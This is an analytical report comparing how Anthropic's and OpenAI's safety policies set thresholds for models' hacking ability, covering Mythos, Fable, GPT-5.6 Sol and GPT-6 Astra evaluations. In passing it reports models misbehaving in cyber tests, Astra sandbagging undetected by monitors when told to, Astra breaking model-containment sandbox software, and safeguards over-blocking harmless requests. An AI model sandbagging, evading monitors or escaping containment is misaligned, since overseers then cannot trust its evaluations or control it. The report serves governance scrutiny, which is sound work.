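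OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof when it assessed autonomy. It had taken precautions on hacking because it couldn't rule out High capability, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence of High capability as enough, while admitting that it had no robust test and was relying on substitutes. Under the standard it applied to hacking, OpenAI would have had to rule out High autonomy before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely among its own staff.

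## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic assesses cyber capability without a formal safety-level threshold

The arguments over OpenAI's High level were about how to interpret a written threshold, but since October 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no threshold that covers hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a model from general release because of its hacking ability, though the policy did not require this.

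### A general threshold in 2023

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said catastrophes could come from models acting in ways nobody intended or from people misusing them, for example to create biological or cyber threats. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model caused directly and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic graded the danger in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its models at the time at ASL-2.

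Under Anthropic's 2023 definition, a model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks, for example by spreading abilities to more people, lowering costs or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic didn't limit the definition to any one field, so a model that was dangerous only as a hacking tool could have reached ASL-3. In that sense Anthropic had a cyber threshold, but it had no cyber test. It worked on bioweapons first and expected to develop cyber tests with outside experts later, before the risk became substantial.

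Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure its weights against most non-state thieves before training could continue. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours per subject trying to get help in causing a catastrophe from it, with its safeguards on, and failed. They had to cover cybersecurity "at a minimum", even if the model had reached ASL-3 because of its knowledge of biology. Anthropic allowed one exception, for vetted users whose legitimate work depended on the dangerous abilities. Its example was cancer research, but security research fits the description at least as well.

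A model could also reach ASL-3 by passing at least half of a set of autonomy tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. Anthropic published five placeholder tasks. Three involved attacking computer systems or stealing credentials, so passing those three would have been enough. The targets were very weak, and Anthropic described the machines in one task as "totally undefended". Anthropic meant the tasks to give early warning that a model might spread and survive by itself, and was interested in hacking only as a means to that. The tasks are still the closest Anthropic's policy has come to a pass mark for hacking.

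For ASL-4, Anthropic offered only "an early guess". One possible criterion was that AI models accounted for most of the danger to national security in a major field such as cyberattacks. This is an odd criterion for a policy meant to prevent harm. If AI played a part in 40 of this year's 100 most serious attacks and 60 of next year's, the criterion would be met only after dozens of attacks involving AI. It also describes AI models collectively, so nobody could test a single model against it.

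### October 2024: "Cyber Operations"

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the general misuse threshold with specific thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Cyber was the only item on a separate list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic defined "Cyber Operations" as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware and running extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions.

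Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a threshold. The first was that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". The second was that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The distinction is reasonable, because a software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can release a fix to every customer, although customers still have to install it and a hospital may take months to do so.

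Anthropic's description is at least as precise as the thresholds its competitors have used. "Enhance or automate" covers both uplift and autonomy, so it clearly includes a model that makes professional hackers ten times faster but needs their constant help. OpenAI's definition of High leaves that case unclear. "Sophisticated" excludes a model that can extort thousands of badly protected dental practices but can't carry out more advanced attacks. Anthropic could have used the description as a threshold by attaching safeguards to it.

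Anthropic promised to consult experts, to test models either before or after deployment, and to document any notable results. On restricting access, it committed only to "considering the implementation of tiered access controls or phased deployments", which did not require it to adopt either measure.

Because Anthropic had no cyber threshold, its rule for doubtful cases didn't apply to cyber either. For CBRN weapons and AI research, the company had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". OpenAI followed the same principle when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level. If Anthropic had been equally unsure about a model's hacking ability, its policy wouldn't have required further safeguards.

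The policy also did not tie the security of a model's weights to the model's hacking ability. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attack chains using zero-days. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model wouldn't add much to what those groups could already do. But a model that builds zero-day exploit chains could give ordinary criminals the same ability. The standard might then be too weak to stop the criminals it covers, and the policy had no cyber threshold that would have required stronger security.

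### 2025: new thresholds for other dangers

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a second CBRN threshold, for models that substantially help state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two, but left the cyber entry unchanged. Anthropic also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

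Anthropic did so within two months, with Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic had not established that the model passed the threshold for ASL-3 but couldn't rule it out, and applied the stronger protections anyway. That threshold concerned CBRN weapons. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic said that capability thresholds "tell us when we need to upgrade the protections for a given model".

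Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, has the same cyber entry as the two versions before it. The policy required Anthropic to test Opus 4's cyber ability at some point and write up anything notable, but no test result would have obliged the company to change the model's safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's closest competitors, both had capability thresholds for cyber, while Anthropic had them only for other dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds first among the elements that twelve developers' policies share.

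### 2026: cyber disappears from the policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with new kinds, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research in key fields. None of them covers cyber, and the "Cyber Operations" entry has been removed. The changelog calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and doesn't mention cyber. Sixteen months earlier, in 2024, Anthropic had said it would use its investigations to determine the cyber thresholds and safeguards "in a future iteration of this policy".

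Anthropic gave general reasons for making the policy more flexible. It could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, and it had found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid". It now preferred to state what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its systems. It also thought that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. None of these reasons explains why Anthropic kept thresholds for biology and AI research but had none for cyber.

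Anthropic may have omitted a formal cyber threshold partly because its definition of catastrophe changed. In 2023 an attack that cost $300 billion would have counted as catastrophic. In 2026 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and wrote that it wanted the policy to focus on the risks it prioritised most. Few cyberattacks would meet that standard. This explanation is an inference, since Anthropic gives no reason for the omission in the policy.

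Hacking can still affect the policy's assessments indirectly. "Weapons development" is one of the key fields in the automated research threshold, though Anthropic tests only AI research for now. Hacking also matters if a model does it unprompted, because that is evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Neither threshold covers a criminal who uses a model to hack.

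Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February without adding a cyber threshold. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, covers the same four subjects, with one renamed, and requires Anthropic to publish extra risk analyses between its regular reports. For a model used only inside the company, this requirement depends on the risks of misalignment and automated research, so a large gain in hacking ability alone would not trigger it.

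| Versions | Place of cyber in the policy | What a worrying result required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Included in the general misuse threshold for ASL-3 | Stronger security, and cyber testing by experts before release |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | Listed for investigation, with no threshold | Documentation, and considering limits on access |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Not among the four thresholds | Nothing specific to cyber |

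In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53. The framework covers "cyber offense" and uses tiers to evaluate what models can do in each area of risk. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the framework's tiers could bind the company more tightly than the policy does.

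However, the tiers have not been prominent in Anthropic's conclusions about cyber capability. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that a version of the model scored in the Tier 2 range for harmful manipulation but gave no tier for cyber.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because of its leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In 2024 Anthropic had cited defensive uses as a reason that cyber might not need stronger safeguards, but in 2026 they were part of its case for restricting a model.

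Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, with Mythos Preview in April about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This matters for zero-days, because an attacker has to find one before exploiting it. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws but only slightly better at finding them mainly makes known flaws more dangerous, especially for organisations that are slow to install updates.

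The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, which was the first model to beat the institute's small test network. This shows that the model could carry out an attack with many steps without help. But the network was weakly defended, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against hardened targets.

Mythos Preview very probably had the ability Anthropic described in 2024. A large advance in exploitation would "significantly enhance" sophisticated attacks, and the definition doesn't require hardened targets or full automation. Even so, under versions 2.0 to 2.2 Anthropic would only have had to test the model, document the results and consider restricting access.

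Version 3.1, in force from 2 April, required even less. The four thresholds did not cover hacking by users. Some of Anthropic's other commitments depended on its competitors. One was to delay a model if Anthropic had a clear lead, but it applied to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's duties on risk reports concerned what it must publish. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on releases, and the policy did not require them to hold back a model because of its hacking ability.

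In its notes on version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development "in any circumstances" in which it deemed a pause appropriate, even if the policy didn't require one. It said that this had already been true under version 3.0 and that readers had asked for clearer wording. Anthropic therefore undertook Project Glasswing at its own discretion, not because the policy required it.

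The 2023 version would probably have required something similar. Mythos Preview plausibly lowered the cost of a very damaging attack, compared with using search engines and textbooks, by enough to count as ASL-3. Anthropic would then have had to show that experts couldn't get help with catastrophic cyberattacks from the model, or limit it to vetted users under the exception. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed judging potential partners for such access by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was.

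Some descriptions of the episode don't clearly distinguish what Anthropic assessed from what it had to assess. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial set of online notes, lists cyber among the threats assessed for Mythos Preview under version 3.0, though the policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's own wording can also be confusing, as when it wrote in June that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". For hacking, that can't refer to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. It might refer to a tier in the compliance framework, or simply mean that the company had become worried.

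### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it offered the model in two forms because of the model's "powerful capabilities". Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, while Claude Fable 5, the general version, came with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, biology, cyber and the development of frontier models triggered the classifiers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered the user instead.

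Unlike the biology classifiers, the cyber classifiers were not tied to a written threshold, though a user whose request was blocked would see no difference. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

This arrangement made Opus 4.8 a kind of unofficial cyber threshold. Anthropic was willing to let the public use Opus 4.8's hacking skills, but not Mythos 5's. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had described Opus 4.8 as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity. A real model is in one way a better reference point than a phrase such as "hardened targets", because outsiders can test it. But Anthropic hasn't specified in the policy how much more capable than Opus 4.8 a model must be before it needs the stricter treatment.

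Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and less capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on the two Opus models. This is sensible if the Opus safeguards were right, but comparing the models' capabilities can't establish that.

Anthropic made the same kind of comparison for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Its card covers evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy in one chapter and cyber in another. In the first, Anthropic judged the model against written thresholds and found that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. In the cyber chapter, Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.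 These tests mostly concern software flaws, so they are better evidence about exploits than about whole operations against a company's network. Anthropic concluded that the model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5.

That conclusion did not trigger a prescribed set of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that, because of the model's greater cyber ability, "we have opted for a wider safety margin", which meant continuing to block some harmless requests. But it also relaxed one restriction by letting all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Claude Opus 5 already allowed. Anthropic is therefore treating finding flaws as less dangerous than exploiting them.

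| Model | Anthropic's cyber conclusion | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Selected defenders and software providers |
| Opus 4.8 | Much less capable than Mythos Preview | General; answers blocked requests to Fable 5 |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Less capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Strongest of any model Anthropic had released | Fable 5.1 general; direct access to Mythos 5.1 for vetted users |

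Anthropic at first let vetted users of Mythos 5.1 have only the life sciences restrictions relaxed, and planned to offer the same for the cyber restrictions later. Meanwhile, every business on its Enterprise plan could use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. A threshold that led only to "release" or "no release" would not have allowed these different kinds of access.

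In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. It could not make a similar judgment about either model's cyber capability, because version 3.4 still contained no cyber threshold.

Comparisons with earlier models can also hide gradual progress. If each of four successive models is 20 per cent better at hacking than the last, no single step looks large, but the fourth is about twice as good as the model they started from. Anthropic reduces this problem by comparing new models with several older ones, but its policy does not commit it to keeping any of them as a fixed reference. Google DeepMind used a fixed reference, the tools of 2024, until September 2025.

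Anthropic has published a more explicit scale, still in draft, for a related problem: the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It has asked for criticism of the draft. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe only if it gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or made a harmful task much quicker, cheaper or less demanding of skill. Anthropic's example was Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in 2021. A model that found the flaw before disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same.

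The scale shows clearly why a zero-day matters more than an N-day, and it measures uplift against a baseline that changes as the available tools change. However, it rates failures of safeguards and doesn't set how capable a model must be before those safeguards are needed.

### Discretion or a written line

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that in April it restricted Mythos Preview without first having to decide whether a test network was "reasonably hardened" or whether a set of exploits covered "many" critical systems. OpenAI's experience with High shows how much such wording can be disputed. Anthropic could also fit the safeguards to the problem, giving defenders the full model, blocking exploitation for the public and later letting everyone look for flaws. It could change course within months as it learned more.

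Anthropic's record with other thresholds also shows that they are hard to write. Between February and July 2026, it revised its AI research threshold twice and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once. It said the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A cyber threshold would probably have needed as many revisions, since the value of a hacking skill changes whenever defenders improve.

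But those revisions are also an argument for writing thresholds down. Anthropic published each change, so readers could see what was different and object to it. Because the policy has no formal cyber threshold, readers would have no earlier wording to compare with a new decision if Anthropic changed its mind about how much hacking ability the public should have. Anthropic acknowledged a form of this problem in version 3.0, where it wrote that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

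The lack of a formal threshold also makes it hard to judge the move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. In April Anthropic considered the first Mythos-class model too dangerous for general release, and two months later it released another Mythos-class model with classifiers. That decision may well have been right, but the policy doesn't specify how effective cyber classifiers must be. It does set a standard for known biological weapons, which is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously.

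Outsiders also can't tell whether a restriction was necessary, because without a threshold Anthropic didn't have to say which capabilities justified it. A company may gain attention by announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell. Epoch AI's mixed findings show that the case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on what one measures. The evidence was good if the threshold required only the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, but weaker if it also required a large advance in finding them.

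Reviewers disagreed about whether the wider shift towards flexibility was justified. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and complained that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was more favourable, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep.

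GovAI's argument is persuasive for promises to pause while competitors race ahead, but much less so for the cyber commitments. On cyber, Anthropic had promised only to consult, test, document and consider. These commitments were easy to keep, and Anthropic went on testing and documenting anyway, so there was no need to drop them as unrealistic.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi agreed with Anthropic's verdict on biology but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A cyber threshold might also have given little warning, since Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploitation. This is a good reason to let a company act before a model reaches a threshold, but it doesn't justify having no threshold at all.

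A threshold is only a minimum, which weakens the argument from speed. Anthropic is free to be more cautious than its biology thresholds require, and it could have restricted Mythos Preview just as quickly in April if it had also had a cyber threshold. A threshold would have made a difference if the company had wanted to release a model that its earlier commitments restricted. The April decision shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up some sales for safety on that occasion, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

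Anthropic could also give outsiders a way to check its cyber decisions without setting a single threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies provide detailed attack scenarios and state the assumptions behind each threat model. If Anthropic published both for its cyber decisions, readers could see which steps of an attack Mythos Preview had made easier and which steps Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.

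Anthropic seems to accept that capability thresholds may be useful in law. Its June 2026 proposals for legislation (Anthropic, 2026) would decide which developers to regulate mainly by computing power and money, but they suggest that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. For its own cyber policy, Anthropic would only need to restore its sentence from October 2024 and attach a safeguard, such as limiting the full model to vetted users until the company can show that its classifiers work.

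## April to December 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol stays below Critical and Astra reaches it

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written definition of Critical cyber capability when its models became good enough at hacking to worry the company. A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things without human help: build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets. In 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell below this level, and that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached it.

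### Sol finds the parts of an exploit chain

OpenAI used one test, VulnLMP, specifically to decide whether Sol was Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test gives a model the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and enough computing power to pursue many lines of research at once for days. A crash counts only as a lead. Stronger evidence requires a result that testers can reproduce and that a separate system confirms has a real effect on security.

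Sol found credible flaws in hardened software and turned some of them into exploitation primitives, the building blocks of an exploit. With one flaw that Sol turned into a primitive, GPT-5.5 could only crash the program. But Sol never combined these primitives into a complete exploit chain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* names Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google's Chrome) among the targets and cites the lack of a full chain as a reason Sol wasn't Critical.

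OpenAI thought Sol fell short of Critical mainly because of poor judgement. Sol searched widely enough, but it was bad at deciding which leads to pursue and at telling exploitable flaws from ones that could only cause a crash. A skilled person could probably supply some of the missing judgement with a few hints, so Sol may have been closer to Critical as a tool for experts than as an attacker working alone. The definition covers only a model working alone. OpenAI also placed Terra and Luna, the smaller models in the family, below Critical because they were weaker than Sol on other hacking tests.

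### The words that Sol failed

OpenAI concluded that Sol had produced no "functional critical severity exploits" for any of the tested projects "in standard configurations". This wording clarifies some points that the definition leaves open. Building blocks for an exploit don't count as "functional", however good they are. "All severity levels" includes the most severe, so a model that can exploit only minor flaws isn't Critical. A break-in doesn't count if someone has switched off the target's normal defences. OpenAI didn't have to interpret "many", because Sol produced no qualifying exploits.

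How OpenAI applied "without human intervention" is less clear. It described Sol's research campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but didn't say whether people or software redirected them. If people did, Sol failed even with help the definition rules out, which strengthens the case for keeping it below Critical.

Outside tests complicate the verdict. Irregular, the security company that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, now had a benchmark called FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can break into current phones, databases and other real products. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file, and succeeds only if it recovers a hidden value that proves it met the objective. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges and Sol solved 19 of 197.

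Some of those successes were functional zero-day exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one that let someone with a read-only account on a widely used database server run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that finding it would typically take an experienced practitioner several days. Another let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files on phones with the latest security updates. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found.

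Both models could therefore build at least a few functional zero-day exploits for real systems. Sol failed VulnLMP on the word "functional", but these exploits were functional, which leaves "many" and "hardened" as possible reasons they weren't enough. Irregular's finding of "clear limitations against hardened targets" supports the second. Yet a fully updated phone from a major vendor is hardened in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI didn't explain why such a phone fell short. The verdict was reasonable, since only about one challenge in ten was solved and no attempt against a browser succeeded, but it depended on reading "many" and "hardened" strictly.

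One of Sol's successes was a borderline case of a "zero-day". Irregular asked the model to break out of a sandboxed program. Sol noticed that the developers had added a fix to their public source code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix was for, and completed its attack about four hours into the test. Because the maintainers already knew about the flaw, it wasn't a zero-day, so strictly it wouldn't count towards Critical. But users didn't have the fix until the next release, four days later. Irregular called it an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

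OpenAI relied on outside testing for the operations part of the definition. Its list of tests no longer included the cyber range it had used to assess earlier models, and VulnLMP covers exploits rather than operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Sol completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Sol reached step 21 of 23 three times on a second range, Doing Life, but never completed it. That range adds antivirus software on every machine and switches off outdated protocols.

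According to OpenAI, AISI judged Sol capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak security, once it had access and someone had directed it to attack. This would be an end-to-end operation against a target that isn't hardened. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, Sol's average success rate was 28 per cent. As before, the model stayed below Critical because the definition requires hardened targets, although nobody had directly tested for the other requirement, a novel strategy.

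### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. As it had in February with GPT-5.3-Codex at the High level, OpenAI treated being unable to rule out the capability as enough reason to tighten safeguards.

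On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, replacing a precaution with a positive finding in 25 days. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The finding is open to criticism that the precaution wasn't, because OpenAI now has to show that the model did what the definition describes.

OpenAI didn't specify which limb Astra had met, and its plain-language explanation paraphrases only the exploit limb. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra could develop "ways" to exploit unknown flaws, and on 3 September its *Safety overview* (2026) changed this to "new ways". The added word doesn't bring the explanation much closer to either limb, because the exploit limb requires an unknown flaw but not a new method of exploiting it, and the operations limb requires the whole strategy to be novel.

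OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence. OpenAI had replaced much of its testing by then. It retired its capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because models were solving nearly everything in them. It also retired VulnLMP, the test that had kept Sol below Critical eight weeks earlier, so it published no VulnLMP result for Astra. Instead, it used several public and internal benchmarks, along with long tests supervised by its own security experts.

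### The browser and the operating system

The expert-led tests are the strongest evidence for the exploit limb. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a starting prompt, the target's source code and working copies, common research tools and web access. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, copies of itself working on parts of the task. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but OpenAI barred them from giving the model ideas or influencing its research. In ordinary AI-assisted security research, a person usually picks the part of the program to examine and steers the model away from dead ends.

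In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and built an exploit chain that ran commands on the host computer, outside the sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it did so in another 12 hours.

The second success matters more because, without it, the test would have had the same weakness as an attack on a system with its defences turned off, and OpenAI had excluded such attacks when it assessed Sol. The request to try again was a human intervention of a sort, but it only corrected the experts' own mistake and gave Astra no guidance on how to proceed. A criminal who started with the right version would not have needed to make the request.

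In the operating system test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened configuration and, within 12 hours, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had chained several flaws together, but wrote in the system card that the finished exploit used only one. The exploit limb doesn't require a chain, so either version would count. The attack was "local", meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. That makes it much less useful alone than an attack through a web page, but very useful as a later step in an operation.

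Astra had a working exploit chain against the browser version that people install, whereas Sol had only building blocks for a browser exploit. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because users might not yet have fixes. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how hardened the targets were.

### A perfect score and a refreshed benchmark

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100 per cent, even on its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI listed the score among the headline results in its launch announcement.

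In the system card, OpenAI warned that the score might be "artificially inflated" because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published flaw, exploited that one instead, and still got full marks. The benchmark also allows five attempts per flaw and gives full credit for one complete success, so the score doesn't show how reliably Astra can exploit a flaw.

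Even without contamination, the score would be weak evidence of Critical capability. The flaws are N-days, and the model receives a description of each one and the code that fixed it, so ExploitBench doesn't require the model to find flaws itself. It also tests V8 alone, without the rest of the browser.

OpenAI then built its own version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than Sol and used much less computation. It also found two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported, and used them in its attacks, although the test didn't require finding new flaws.

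noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on a small company's blog, objects that Astra's score falls from 100 to 39 per cent on the new version. The objection is a good one against using the perfect score as a measure of skill. It does less damage to the Critical designation. OpenAI reported the new results as rates of full control, while ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives partial credit, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. More importantly, the definition has no pass mark for known flaws. A model that exploits 39 per cent of fresh N-days and also finds two zero-days along the way has provided better evidence than one that exploits every old N-day.

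Two of OpenAI's other benchmarks address gaps in this evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, but the owners of industrial and banking systems seldom publish theirs. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without its source code, using 262 files built from 19 private programs. Astra solved 99.2 per cent within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for Sol.

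Sandbox Bench covers 22 pieces of software of the kinds OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra broke ten and Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Ten successes fit the word "many" better than two do. However, OpenAI said that stronger layers surround this software and that it doesn't rely on the software alone. The products and their flaws are real, but OpenAI didn't present the products as hardened critical systems.

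### What Irregular found

Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Sol's score is higher than in July, when it solved 19 of 197, because FrontierCyber changes as vendors update their products and flaws become public. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only when they are tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

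| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| FrontierCyber, rated Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, rated Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, rated Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, seven rated Elite | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-stage scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and databases. One let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the browser case Irregular described, the testers had disabled the sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape.

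This seems to contradict OpenAI's tests, in which its experts watched Astra escape a browser's sandbox. Differences between the two sets of tests could explain the conflict. OpenAI ran Astra for 41 hours in total with up to 64 subagents, gave it source code and let it use the web. Irregular blocked internet access, and many of its targets were physical devices. If Irregular also allowed less time or fewer subagents, Astra's failures there show what it can do under tighter limits. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, so by that rule a documented success counts for more than a failure in another test.

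Irregular's Elite result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the seven challenges were a random sample of very hard ones, failing all of them would rule out only a true success rate above about 35 per cent. The difficulty ratings are predictions based on features such as the strength of a target's defences and how closely experts have examined it. Both models did better on challenges rated Hard than on those rated Medium, so the predictions aren't very accurate. Still, FrontierCyber tests models on more real products than any of OpenAI's published tests, and the failures came at the level of difficulty where the definition of Critical requires success.

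OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nothing suggests that Astra did this in Irregular's tests, but in future OpenAI may find it harder to rule out a capability by showing that a model failed.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, compares OpenAI's expert tests with Irregular's findings and concludes that outside testing supports the increase in capability "while showing its limits". OpenAI included Irregular's negative findings in its system card and still judged that Astra met the threshold, but didn't explain how it had weighed them.

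### Whether the targets amount to "many"

Most of the exploit limb is easy to check against this evidence.

| Words in the exploit limb | Best published evidence for Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "Identify and develop" zero-day exploits | Unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Yes |
| "Functional" | A browser chain that worked on the official stable release | Yes |
| "All severity levels" | Flaws ranging from deleting text messages on a phone to full control of a computer | Probably |
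| "Many" | Two hardened targets, and dozens of others that may not qualify | Not shown directly |
| "Hardened" | The browser and operating system, but no "fully hardened" target in Irregular's tests | Yes, for the two |
| "Real-world critical systems" | Widely used software, but no industrial or banking system | Depends on the reading |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts barred from steering, with one request to retry | Yes |

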